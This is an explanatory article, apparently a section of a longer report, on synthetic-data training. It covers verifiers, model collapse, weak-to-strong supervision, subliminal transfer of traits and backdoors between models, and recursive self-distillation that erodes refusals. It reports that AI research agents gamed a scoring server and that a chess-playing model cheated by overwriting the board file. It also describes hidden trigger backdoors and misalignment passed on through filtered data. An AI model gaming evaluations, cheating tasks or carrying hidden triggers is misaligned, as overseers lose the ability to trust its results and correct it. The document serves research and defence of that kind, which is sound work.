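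Shared errors also limit the value of adding more verifiers. In the worked example, the developer could add a second verifier with the same acceptance rates as the better one and keep only the answers that both accept. If their mistakes are independent, only 4% of wrong answers survive, and 97% of the resulting data is right. If the second verifier makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, that figure stays at 88%.

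Even a different type of judge may not be independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with "decision models", another kind of automated grader, and found that their errors were correlated. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even at high effort. Shared training data, unstated conventions in the grading rules, or disagreement among the human raters might explain this, but the study could not separate these causes.

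Still, a different model is usually a better judge than the generator itself. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models and found the largest gains when the generator and verifier came from different families. The more a generator's solutions resembled the verifier's own, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted. Training models to reason made them better at checking other families' work but reduced what they gained from checking their own. A developer can therefore choose a judge whose solutions to the same problems differ from the generator's.

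### Models that judge themselves

Self-checking needs only the model itself and computing time, but it is the least likely check to catch a mistake. When Song and colleagues asked models to score their own answers from 1 to 10, the most common score from every model was 10. Lu and colleagues suggest that gains are also small because some models already check their work while solving a problem. Two of the strongest model families they tested wrote phrases such as "let me check" in 73% and 96% of their solutions, which left fewer mistakes for a separate check to catch.

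Developers without an answer key often use majority voting, in which the model answers a question many times and the most common answer counts as correct. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) lists this among the main sources of reward for self-training. Voting works if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. If it gives the right answer 35% of the time and a particular wrong answer 45% of the time, voting over many attempts will almost always choose the wrong one. Training on that wrong answer then makes it even more common.

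Self-checking also runs out of useful corrections. Song and colleagues put four models through repeated rounds on school maths problems, and the gap between the models' ability to check answers and their ability to produce them fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, regardless of model size. Accuracy on a single attempt rose, but the chance that at least one of many attempts was right fell. The models had lost some rare correct solutions that later rounds of search would have needed. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) gives a mathematical model of the slowdown in which the gap drives learning, so progress slows as the gap shrinks.

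*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training a model to check its solutions improved both its checking and its problem-solving, whereas training it to solve problems did not improve its checking correspondingly. Song and colleagues also got better results by combining different ways of asking a model to judge answers. For a small Qwen-2 model, filtering answers by the probability that they were "Correct" gave a gain of 5.3 points, and filtering by the score in a written assessment gave 2.8. Keeping only answers that passed both checks gave 7.7.

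None of this protects against a fault that affects everything the model writes and judges. *Model-driven feedback could amplify alignment failures*, an early forum post, argued that a model trained on its own judgements could magnify its existing faults, including those in its values. It acknowledged that experiments up to then had shown more benefit than harm. It proposed letting models write critiques while people make the final decision, which limits a model's influence over its own training data but brings back the work of human checking.

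Pu and colleagues cite several later cases in which ratings stopped matching quality. In one, a model's code reviews became more favourable while the code got worse. In another, a model that wrote tasks and a model that solved them increasingly agreed on wrong answers. Graders can also become more lenient from round to round, which raises scores even when the work hasn't improved. A developer can detect this by having the current grader rescore a fixed set of old answers, since higher scores would show that the grader has become more lenient.

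### Whether checking prevents collapse

Several researchers have proposed verification as a cure for model collapse. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, analysed a simple case in which a generator labels examples as one of two types and a verifier removes some of them. If φ is the share of right labels it accepts and ψ is the share of wrong ones, a student with unlimited data learns the task perfectly as long as the generator's error rate stays below

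1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

Above that rate, the student learns the opposite of the truth. The rate is 83% for the better verifier in the worked example and 54% for the worse one. The student learns the truth as long as right labels outnumber wrong ones in the accepted data. A majority is enough because scattered errors cancel out in a large enough dataset. But language models often make the same error on the same kind of question, and more data does not cancel those errors.

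Feng and colleagues also trained a small model to calculate eigenvalues. Its first choice was within 1% of the truth on 20% of problems, and its 50 leading candidates included an answer that accurate on 60%. But the model did no better when it picked the candidate it had assigned the highest probability, so finding the additional good answers required an outside check. A stronger model does not always select better data, however. When Llama-3 selected news summaries written by Llama-2, the student did worse than when Llama-2 selected them itself.

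A biased verifier eventually passes its bias on to models trained on the data it filters. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu et al., 2025) studies linear regression, with each new model trained only on its predecessor's filtered output. The verifier accepts data points that are close enough to its own estimate. Filtering helps at first because it removes noise, but over many rounds the models converge on the verifier's estimate, including any error in it.

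Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's estimate is 10.5 and the first model's is 8. Filtering raises later models' estimates. Their error shrinks to zero as the estimates reach 10, then grows until they settle at 10.5. A stricter verifier changes the speed of this process but not the final estimate. A developer who watched only the early rounds would see steady improvement. A faulty reward can have a similar effect in reinforcement learning, and one led OpenAI's models to mention goblins often.

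Yi and colleagues also saw the early gains in practice. They trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then on its own filtered output for 40 rounds. Its digits came to look about as clear as those from a model trained on 60,000 real images. Without the filter, the images degraded badly.

Instead of rejecting bad data, a developer can repair it. Gillman, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training*, analysed a corrector that moves the generated distribution p towards the best distribution the model could learn, p*:

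corrected distribution = (p + γp*) / (1 + γ)

With γ = 0 there is no correction, and with γ = 1 the result is halfway to the ideal. In the theorem, correction divides the maximum share of error carried from one round to the next by 1 + γ. Suppose there are 40 generated examples for every 100 real ones and the best possible model fits the real data perfectly. The theorem then guarantees that after five rounds at most 13% of the starting error remains without correction, and at most 0.4% with γ = 1. The limited supply of real data adds further error.

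The theorem applies only when the first model is already close to the best possible one, every round includes the original real data, and there is not too much generated data. In the same simplified case, the ratio of generated to real data must be below one half without correction and below one with perfect correction. The corrector also has to draw on p*, which the developer is trying to learn, so the theorem shows how much a good outside signal helps but not where to find one.

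For human movement, Gillman and colleagues found a partial substitute in a physics simulator. Their model turned written descriptions into sequences of body positions, and the simulator replaced each sequence with the closest one that obeyed the laws of physics. When trained on 64 real examples and an equal number of generated ones, the model collapsed over 50 rounds without the simulator but stayed stable with it. The simulator could fix a foot that passed through the floor, but it had no access to the written description, so it could not check whether the movement matched what the user had asked for. Gillman and colleagues call the method self-correction, although the correcting information came from outside the model.

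### When the teacher is more capable than its checkers

As a generator improves, its remaining mistakes become harder to find. Song and colleagues found that the gain from filtering fell as they used larger generators with the same verifier. When a smaller model checked a larger one, there was sometimes no gain. A company that trains its next model on output from its best current one may have no stronger model to use as a judge, and its human experts may struggle to check the hardest material.

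Research on weak-to-strong supervision studies this problem in miniature. A small, weak model stands in for human supervisors, and a larger one stands in for an AI system that people cannot fully check. The weak model labels a set of examples, and the researchers train the strong model using those labels. They also train a copy of the strong model on the true answers, which gives a ceiling. The result is the performance gap recovered:

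PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (ceiling − weak teacher's score)

If the weak teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that scores 70% has a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.5. A student can outperform its teacher because it learned a lot in pretraining, and imperfect labels may be enough to show it which of its abilities to use. It can also learn to reproduce the teacher's mistakes.

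In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for better ways to train a student model with 4 billion parameters using a teacher with 0.5 billion. The task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR (performance gap recovered) of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

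One of the agents' methods, which reached a PGR of 0.78, shows how such a gain is possible. It estimated how likely the weak teacher was to be wrong on each example, using clues such as the teacher's confidence and whether the untrained strong model agreed with it. It then combined this estimate with the strong model's own preference to produce a corrected label. The student was trained on these labels, and the process was repeated with its improved predictions.

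According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method also worked on new tasks, with a PGR of 0.94 in maths and 0.47 in coding. The second-best reached 0.75 in maths but made coding performance worse. Wen and colleagues then tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect they didn't draw out the strong model's preferences well enough, since they tried only one simple way of asking.

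The agents also found ways to cheat. On maths problems, one ignored the weak teacher and chose the most common answer. On coding problems, agents ran the code to find out whether it worked. Some changed one test prediction at a time and worked out the correct label from the change in score. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks and disqualified the entries they caught.

The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that compared them with the true answers and returned a score. This was a large advantage that supervisors of a more capable AI system would lack. The weak teacher supplied the training labels, but the agents used the server's reliable scores to guide their search for a method. Anthropic hopes that methods found this way will carry over to tasks with no clear score, such as judging research plans. The failure to transfer to Sonnet 4 is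 a reason for caution, though it was a single trial.

In a later study, Anthropic came closer to the real problem by having a weaker model design safety training for a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its usual alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that used about 2,000 training examples and closed 65% of the distance to a perfect score on a set of safety tests. The released version of Opus 4.8 had closed 72%. Across the wider study, a monitoring model found attempts at cheating in 39 of about 1,600 agent transcripts.

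Safety benchmarks were the verifier here, so the result covers only the failures they measure. Anthropic says that some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark, and that it did not test whether the improvements persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

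## Which model writes the data, and what filtering misses

Training data can pass on a trait of the model that wrote it, even after a verifier has confirmed that every solution is correct and a content filter has removed every sentence that shows an unwanted attitude. This can happen because the exact choice of words, or even of digits, depends on the model, and neither check covers that. When a student model acquires a teacher model's trait from data that does not mention or show the trait, researchers call it subliminal learning.

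### The original experiments

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) discovered the effect with lists of numbers. They instructed a model to love owls and had it continue lists such as "285, 574, 384". A filter discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers in the required format. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls, and asked it questions such as "What's your favorite animal?" It named owls far more often than before the fine-tuning.

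The study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students mentioned their teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite. Training on numbers therefore did not by itself cause the change. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers.

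In an experiment closer to a real safety problem, Cloud and colleagues used a teacher model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. The teacher wrote lists of numbers, and the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Students trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. In another version, the misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on maths problems, and the filter kept only solutions with correct answers and harmless reasoning. The student still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not. A developer who trains successive models on maths solutions filtered only for correctness is using a weaker filter than this one.

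The evidence for inherited misalignment is weaker than the evidence for inherited preferences. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, describe the inherited misalignment as diffuse and modest. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, could not reliably produce it in open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

Cloud and colleagues also looked for the trait in the data. They read many examples, asked models to classify them, and put examples in a model's prompt to see whether it could pick up the pattern. None of these methods reliably found the trait. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected a GPT-4.1 nano student but not one based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o affected each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint, or saved set of weights. The numbers therefore seem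 to contain patterns that affect only models with a common origin.

### Why imitation on any data can pass on a trait

Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that explains part of this. A model with only two weights, u and v, illustrates the idea. Suppose its output on number prompts is u + v and its owl score, which measures its preference for owls, is 3u. Both weights start at 1, so the number output is 2 and the owl score is 3. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises u to 1.1, which also raises its number output to 2.1.

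A student with the original weights now trains to output 2.1 on number prompts. Both weights affect that output equally, so training raises each of them to 1.05. The student's owl score rises from 3 to 3.15, half the teacher's increase, although its training data contained nothing about owls.

A student that starts with different weights may move the other way. With u = 1.2 and v = 1, it outputs 2.2 on number prompts. Training it to match the teacher's lower output reduces each weight by 0.05, so the owl score drops from 3.6 to 3.45.

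For a model of any size, let d be the teacher's small change in weights from the shared starting point, and let J be the matrix that gives the effect of each weight on each output for the training data. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. One training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJd. The dot product of this direction with the teacher's own change is

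d · (JᵀJd) = |Jd|²

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the data is about. It moves the student closer unless the teacher's change has no effect on the teacher's outputs for that data.

The theorem assumes that teacher and student start from the same weights, that the teacher has not moved far from them, and that the student takes a single, sufficiently small step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) calls it a local result for this reason. Real training takes thousands of steps, and the theorem does not guarantee that the later ones still move the student towards the teacher.

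Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, checked the later steps in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones with no meaning. They trained a teacher on the digits, then trained a student with the same starting weights to match only the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. The student recognised an average of 55% of real digits over 100 runs, compared with 10% for guessing.

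On 78% of the steps, the change that improved imitation also slightly improved digit recognition. The overlap was tiny (an average cosine of 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation), but its effect accumulated over training. Kitkana and Arora had to know which trait to measure before they could remove the overlapping part. When they removed it from every step, digit accuracy fell to 10%, while the student imitated the spare outputs as well as before.

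### Skills, backdoors and cheating

A one-line prompt can give a model a preference for owls, so the owl result is weak evidence about more complicated faults. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley et al., 2026) tested traits that are harder to produce, using Qwen models and the same base model for teacher and student in each test.

| Trait | Data the student saw | Comparison | Student | Teacher |
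|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a random formula (share of variance explained) | Word lists and general answers | 27% for a simple linear fit | 38% | 92% |
| Counting letters correctly | General answers | 27.3% before training | 59.8% | 95.2% |
| Answering in French if the prompt contains a female name | Number lists | 0.0% with a male name | 23.5% | 95.5% |
| Trying to hack a chess game | Number lists | 10.9% before training | 58.3% | Nearly 100% |

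The formula came from a small neural network with random weights, so the student could not have seen it in pretraining. The French rule is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. The number lists contained neither the trigger nor any French. In the chess test, the model can beat its opponent only by cheating, for example by overwriting the file that records the board. Students of teachers without the cheating behaviour tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games, which rules out training on numbers alone as the cause.

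Except in the letter-counting test, these students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens rather than from its text alone. When trained on ordinary text, the student learned the answer format for the formula but not the formula. The backdoor did transfer through ordinary number lists, but this took 50 times as many lists, and the French rate peaked at 17.0%. Dubiński and colleagues also strengthened some results by restricting which layers they trained, which is not standard practice. They present the study as proof that such transfer can happen and leave open how much it matters in production.

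The student may also pick up a trait related to the teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, told teachers to prefer one of 30 colours, cities or animals and measured how much each of the 30 answers gained in the student. A teacher that favoured emerald could raise the student's probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". In 75.3% of 900 tests, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite, though the favourite still came first far more often than the one time in 30 expected by chance. A developer who tests a student only for the teacher's known fault could therefore miss a closely related one.

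### Competing explanations

The theorem does not explain how a list of numbers can carry a preference for owls. Zur and colleagues proposed a mechanism called token entanglement, in which raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of certain unrelated numbers because of how the model computes its output. A teacher model that favors owls then writes those numbers more often, and a student that learns to write them becomes more likely to say "owl". Schrodi and colleagues later removed the entangled numbers from the training data and found that the preference still transferred.

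A student model can pick up its teacher's preferences by training on lists of numbers the teacher wrote. Researchers traced this transfer to divergence tokens, the rare positions in a list where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the transfer mostly disappears if training skips these positions. But to find them, a developer must know which preferences to compare.

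Both proposals concern where the signal sits in the data. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) instead examines what changes inside the student. A model processes text as long lists of internal numbers called activations, and adding a fixed list to them, called a steering vector, can push its behaviour in a particular direction. Blank and colleagues measured how the instruction to love an animal shifted the teacher's activations on average. Training on the numbers the teacher wrote shifted the student's activations in much the same direction.

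Adding the student's shift to a model that had not been trained on the numbers made it favour the animal, and undoing the shift in the trained student removed over half of the effect. When the researchers blocked the teacher's shift while it wrote the numbers, its students acquired almost none of the preference. Steering also predicted which of 16 animal preferences would transfer. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, neither steering nor subliminal learning changed the model's stated favourite. Different models represent the same concept with different directions, which would explain why numbers from one model family rarely affect models in another.

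A single direction does not account for everything the student learns, though. Dubiński and colleagues trained a steering vector directly on letter counting, and it reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with the student's 59.8%. On counts higher than any in the teacher's training, the vector scored 0% and the student 11.1%. There is also evidence that accidental links between unrelated concepts carry the signal. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that adding random noise to the weights that teacher and student share strengthens the effect.

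*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* raises the more basic doubt that a student model that says "owl" more often may have acquired only the concept, not a preference for owls. Blank and colleagues have some evidence against this for cats, since their student never named the cat as its least favourite animal. The difference matters for safety because a model that often brings up deception is less worrying than one inclined to deceive.

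### Whether the effect depends on the training method

Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights alone and training a small addition to them. The rank sets the size of the addition. For a weight matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, and LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000.

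Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that subliminal learning peaked at a middle LoRA rank and vanished under full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues also found no effect under full fine-tuning in three models. If that held generally, number lists would pose little risk to developers who adjust all the weights.

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) corrected part of this result. Lower ranks need larger training steps, and when the researchers tuned the step size separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favoured cats, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

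Feng and colleagues then tried other ways of restricting a student's training. Penalising large weight changes made high-rank students acquire a trait they otherwise barely picked up. Training on more unique examples had the same effect, but repeating the same examples did not. They suspect that restrictions favour simple solutions, and that a general liking for cats is a simpler way to match the data than many unrelated number habits.

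Full fine-tuning does not offer complete protection either, although it needed orders of magnitude more data than a rank-2 adapter to pass on the trait. Morgulis and Hewitt got transfer under full fine-tuning in four small models by giving the teacher its bias through a trained steering vector instead of a prompt. A developer's generated dataset may contain many millions of examples, so finding no effect with 10,000 or 25,000 is limited reassurance, though it is also not evidence that the effect occurs at full scale.

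A test can also miss a trait if its system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) differs from the one used in training. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same system prompt as in training. With an empty prompt, it did so in 12.9%, close to the 8.9% before training. A developer should therefore test students with the exact system prompt used in fine-tuning, as well as with others. Otherwise, a trait tied to one prompt could go unnoticed and reappear in a product that uses that prompt.

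### Traits that cross between model families

Ordinary prose can carry a bias between unrelated models. Draganov and colleagues had a teacher model with a hidden preference, such as for the United Kingdom or Catholicism, give concise answers to general questions. They removed every answer that mentioned the subject, using fixed rules and a model judge told what to look for. Student models still acquired the preference, even when the teacher and student came from different families, such as Google's Gemma and OpenAI's GPT. The researchers named this phantom transfer. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also describes transfer between models as possible when the questions cover a broad range of subjects.

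The likely reason is that the answers still carry some meaning. Feng and colleagues cite follow-up work in which people and model judges could often recognise traces of the preference in the data. A slightly British turn of phrase looks harmless in a single answer, but a model can learn the preference from thousands of such answers.

In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) therefore examined whole datasets. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, subtracted the average for clean models' answers to the same question, and averaged the differences over the dataset. They then found the words closest to the result. For GPT-4.1 answers with a hidden preference for the UK, these words included "telly", "bloke" and "chap". For Catholicism, they included "dignity" and "compassion".

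With a clean version of the same teacher for comparison, the method identified the subject of the bias with a score of 0.83, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Without one, the score fell to 0.46, because differences in style between models obscured the bias. The method doesn't detect the attitude towards a subject, so a dataset that argues against Catholicism could look the same as one that argues for it. Every dataset in the test came entirely from a biased teacher, whereas a real dataset might contain only a small share of such text.

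Filtering also failed in an experiment closer to what coding agents do. Jürß and Liò cite work by Dixit, who removed every harmful action from records of agents at work and trained a model on the rest. The model still showed an increase in misaligned behaviour.

A student model can acquire a trait even when the model with the trait writes none of the training text. Logit-linear selection, a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues, starts with an existing set of paired answers, one preferred and one rejected. For each pair, the researchers measure how much an instruction such as "You love owls" shifts a model towards the preferred answer, and they keep the pairs with the largest shift. A student trained on these pairs can acquire the trait described in the instruction. The researchers selected the pairs deliberately, but the result suggests that a model used to filter human writing could introduce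 a bias into it.

A model judge's scores can also pass on a hidden trait during reinforcement learning. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student trained only on its own outputs, each scored by a judge with a hidden trait. The student picked up the trait, but not when the researchers removed the difference between this judge's scores and another judge's. Choosing a verifier therefore raises some of the same questions as choosing a teacher.

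### Defences during training

The simplest defence against the patterns in number lists is to use a teacher from a different model family than the student. Dubiński and colleagues trained a student based on Nvidia's Nemotron on answers from their Qwen letter-counting teacher. The student counted 9.5% of items correctly, compared with 9.3% for a control and 9.8% before training. With direct training, it could reach 80.9%. The developer doesn't need to know which trait might transfer, but does need to know the ancestry of both models. Feng and colleagues still found weak transfer between base models, and the defence does not stop phantom transfer.

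Paraphrasing training data requires no knowledge of the hidden trait, but it does not reliably prevent students from acquiring it. When Yanagisawa and colleagues reworded the prompts in their training data, the students still acquired the trait in many of their tests. Gisler, He and Qiu, cited by Jürß and Liò, found that a bias survived faithful paraphrasing of the text and even passed through text that contradicted it.

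Freezing layers means leaving part of the network unchanged during training. Schrodi and colleagues found that the early layers play a large part in the transfer, which suggests freezing those. In Yanagisawa and colleagues' tests, freezing layers only partly reduced the transfer, and the students learned less of the intended task as more layers were frozen.

Their own method, liminal training, adds a penalty for departing from the base model's word-by-word probabilities:

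loss = imitation loss + λ × (divergence from the base model)

The divergence is the same measure that distillation uses, with the base model as the teacher. The weight λ stays at 1 for the first of three passes through the data, then falls steadily to zero. This schedule is meant to keep the student close to the base model while it would otherwise pick up the trait, then let it learn the task.

Averaged over five models, ordinary training on number lists raised the probability of the teacher's favourite animal by 3.0 percentage points, and liminal training raised it by 0.2. When the data was maths reasoning, the increases were 3.3 and 0.85 points. The students' maths scores improved by 23.0 points with ordinary training and 22.2 with liminal training, although Llama-3-8B lost 7.3 points of its gain.

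Yanagisawa and colleagues also trained a student on maths solutions in French and tested it on questions in English. After ordinary training, the student answered in French 74.6% of the time, averaged over the run. With liminal training, the rate stayed at the original 5.5%, but the student's maths score reached only 51.8%, compared with 59.1% after ordinary training. Applying the penalty only in the last pass left 39.1% of answers in French. The French was visible in the training data, so this experiment shows that the method can limit an unwanted style, which is a different problem from limiting a hidden trait.

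Liminal training requires a trustworthy base model, but the developer does not have to know what the trait is. It has not been tested on misalignment, because Yanagisawa and colleagues could not reliably produce any. It failed in Kitkana and Arora's digit network, where it lowered accuracy only from 55% to 49%. The penalty delayed the transfer, which then sped up as the penalty faded.

Feng and colleagues found that several penalties that keep a student close to its starting point made transfer stronger. In logit-linear selection, even a penalty on divergence in probabilities had this effect. The studies differ in which outputs or weights they penalised and when, so they don't directly contradict each other. But a developer can't assume that keeping a student close to its base model will keep a trait out, and should compare students trained with and without the penalty.

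### Defences that look for the trait

Some other methods work only if the developer knows the trait in advance. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes inoculation prompting, in which the developer adds an instruction that brings out the trait, such as "You love owls", to every training example. The instruction then accounts for the pattern in the data, so fitting the data requires less change to the student's default behaviour. The developer leaves the instruction out at test time. This could help with a known habit of flattery, for example, but not with a fault that nobody has noticed.

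Consensus decoding, by Narang and colleagues, instead relies on several datasets for the same task, only a minority of which carry the trait. It keeps the trait out of the answers, but a model trained on an affected dataset still acquires it. If most of the datasets come from teachers with the same fault, the consensus will include it.

Egan and colleagues' own method, STIFLE, searches for an unknown trait. They have one teacher write datasets for several tasks and fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on each. A trait that affects everything the teacher writes should change every copy's weights in about the same way, while the changes from learning skills should vary with the task. So STIFLE looks for a direction in which the copies' weights moved by consistent amounts.

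For example, suppose three copies moved by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 in the direction of the trait and by 1, 5 and 9 in the direction of coding skill. The average change is five times as large for coding. STIFLE in effect divides each average by its variance, which is about 0.007 for the trait and 10.7 for coding. This gives about 150 for the trait and 0.5 for coding, so the trait now has the much larger value.

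The developer can subtract this direction from a student's training update to suppress the trait, or exaggerate it to identify the trait. Egan and colleagues worked out the direction from nine tasks and applied it to a tenth. Subtracting the right amount removed the animal preference without harming performance on the task. A large change along the same direction made the student mention the animal when answering unrelated questions, such as "What is the capital of France?"

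Egan and colleagues write that all earlier defences require knowledge of the trait, a claim that overlooks liminal training. STIFLE works only if the trait passes through the different tasks consistently and is unrelated to the skills those tasks need. It returns a direction whether or not a trait exists, so a person has to interpret the result. The tests covered only animal preferences in one model with rank-8 adapters. A backdoor might not leave the same trace in every task, and Egan and colleagues defer that case to future work.

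### Choosing a teacher

A developer's own previous model is the obvious teacher for its successor. It is often the most capable model available, and the developer has its weights, training history and test results. The main argument against using it is that the successor may start from the same pretrained weights. The successor would then meet the theorem's first condition, and even number lists or correct code may pass on a trait. This risk should be much smaller if the successor is a new network with its own random starting weights. Product names don't reliably show whether two models share starting weights, as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o illustrate, so the developer should record which checkpoint each model started from.

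An outside model avoids the shared starting point if its ancestry is separate. That can be hard to establish, as with the Google and Writer models whose wrong answers nearly always matched. An outside teacher may also be available only as a service that returns text, so the developer can't examine its activations. The developer also usually won't have a clean version of the teacher, and Jürß and Liò's method worked much less well without one.

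Using a teacher from a different model family probably helps more with code, proofs and numerical work than with advice, essays and conversation. The meaning of technical text shows little of the teacher's character, and the patterns that remain mostly affect models from the teacher's own family. In the other kinds of text, the meaning can pass a trait to a model from any family. This is an inference from the two sets of experiments, which differed in more than the type of data.

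Using several teachers makes it less likely that one model's peculiarities dominate the data. It also lets a developer compare teachers by fine-tuning a small trial student on each one's data and asking all the students the same questions. If only one student starts to flatter users, the developer can start by checking its teacher. The comparison won't reveal a fault that all the teachers share, and teachers that have learned from the same earlier model may well share some. It is also unclear how much mixing data from several teachers dilutes a trait, because most of these experiments used a single teacher.

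Checking the data is not enough, whichever teacher the developer chooses. Filters failed on number lists, maths reasoning and ordinary prose, including when the judge knew what to look for. The teacher can be easier to examine than its data because the developer can ask it directly about the subjects the filter removed, vary the system prompt, and try possible triggers. For example, asking the teacher about owls quickly reveals the preference that Cloud and colleagues could not find in the number lists.

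Such questions can still miss a backdoor whose trigger nobody tries, or a model that behaves well only when it appears to be under evaluation. Cloud and colleagues therefore recommend safety tests that examine more than behaviour, and Nature Asia gives monitoring a model's internal mechanisms as an example. Models that select or score the data need the same tests. If testing reveals a fault in the teacher, the developer should repair or replace the teacher and generate the data again, because filtering the old data more strictly may not remove the fault.

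## Testing values after every round

A model that passes its safety tests can become unsafe after a few rounds of training on its own answers, even if those answers were safe at the start. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) trained open models this way. The models refused most harmful requests at first but complied with nearly all of them by the end.

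### Self-distillation with a one-word cue

The models trained by self-distillation, and only the teacher saw the extra context, a short cue such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls". Neither cue contains a request. When the researchers added these cues to harmful requests, the original models complied no more often than they did without them.

There were only 20 training prompts, written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They were requests for help with things like weapons, theft, hacking and self-harm. The two main models, Microsoft's Phi-4 14B and Alibaba's Qwen3 14B, at first refused or gave a safe answer to all 20. In each round, the model produced one answer to one prompt, the training program updated the weights once, and the updated model became the teacher for the next prompt.

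In off-policy training, the teacher generates the answer from the prompt and the cue. The student is given only the prompt and is trained to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. In on-policy training, the student generates the answer from the prompt alone. The teacher is then given that answer followed by the cue and assigns its own probabilities to the same tokens, which the student is trained to match. Both versions hold the teacher's probabilities fixed during each update, because otherwise the model could close the gap between teacher and student by learning to ignore the cue.

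Abdel Sadek and colleagues then tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests that did not include the training prompts. After off-policy training with "Excellent", compliance rose from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% for Qwen3. Phi-4 took four passes through the 20 training prompts (80 updates) and Qwen3 took six (120 updates). On-policy training with the same cue raised compliance to between 47% and 57%. The cue "I like Owls" raised it to as much as 89% for Phi-4. The control cue, "Do not help with my request", lowered compliance or left it about the same.

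Developers wouldn't praise every answer with the same word, so the researchers also had Qwen3 8B play two simulated users, an enthusiastic learner and someone who valued practical advice. Both welcomed refusals, and in on-policy training they praised the model's first ones. Qwen3 14B's compliance still rose from 31% to as much as 64% off-policy and 55% on-policy. The on-policy users could give only positive feedback, so they would also have praised unsafe answers once these appeared. This makes them unrealistic, but it doesn't explain why the model began refusing less often.

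### Why refusals gave way

Two controls show that the rise in compliance depended on repeatedly updating the teacher. Compliance did not rise after ordinary fine-tuning on the original teacher's 20 safe answers, or after off-policy training with a teacher whose weights never changed. Subliminal learning does not explain the rise, because it requires a teacher that already has the trait.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the cue slightly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens, and that repeated training amplifies the change. Suppose a model starts its answer to a harmful request with "Sure" 1% of the time, and the cue raises this to 2%. A student trained by a frozen teacher can reach 2% but no further. If the student then becomes the teacher, the cue raises its probability above 2%, which gives the next round of training a higher target. In the experiment, the trained model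 differed most from the original at the start of its answers. Earlier research had found that safety training mainly affects those first tokens, so a small shift there may be enough to turn a refusal into an answer.

The effect grew with model size. Among six Qwen3 models, compliance fell slightly in the smallest (0.6 billion parameters) and rose by 64 percentage points in the largest (32 billion). Larger models respond more strongly to their context, which would make the cue's effect bigger. The smaller models also complied more often to begin with, so their rates had less room to rise. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call their explanation an initial hypothesis and do not yet know which properties of a cue matter.

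### How far the result reaches

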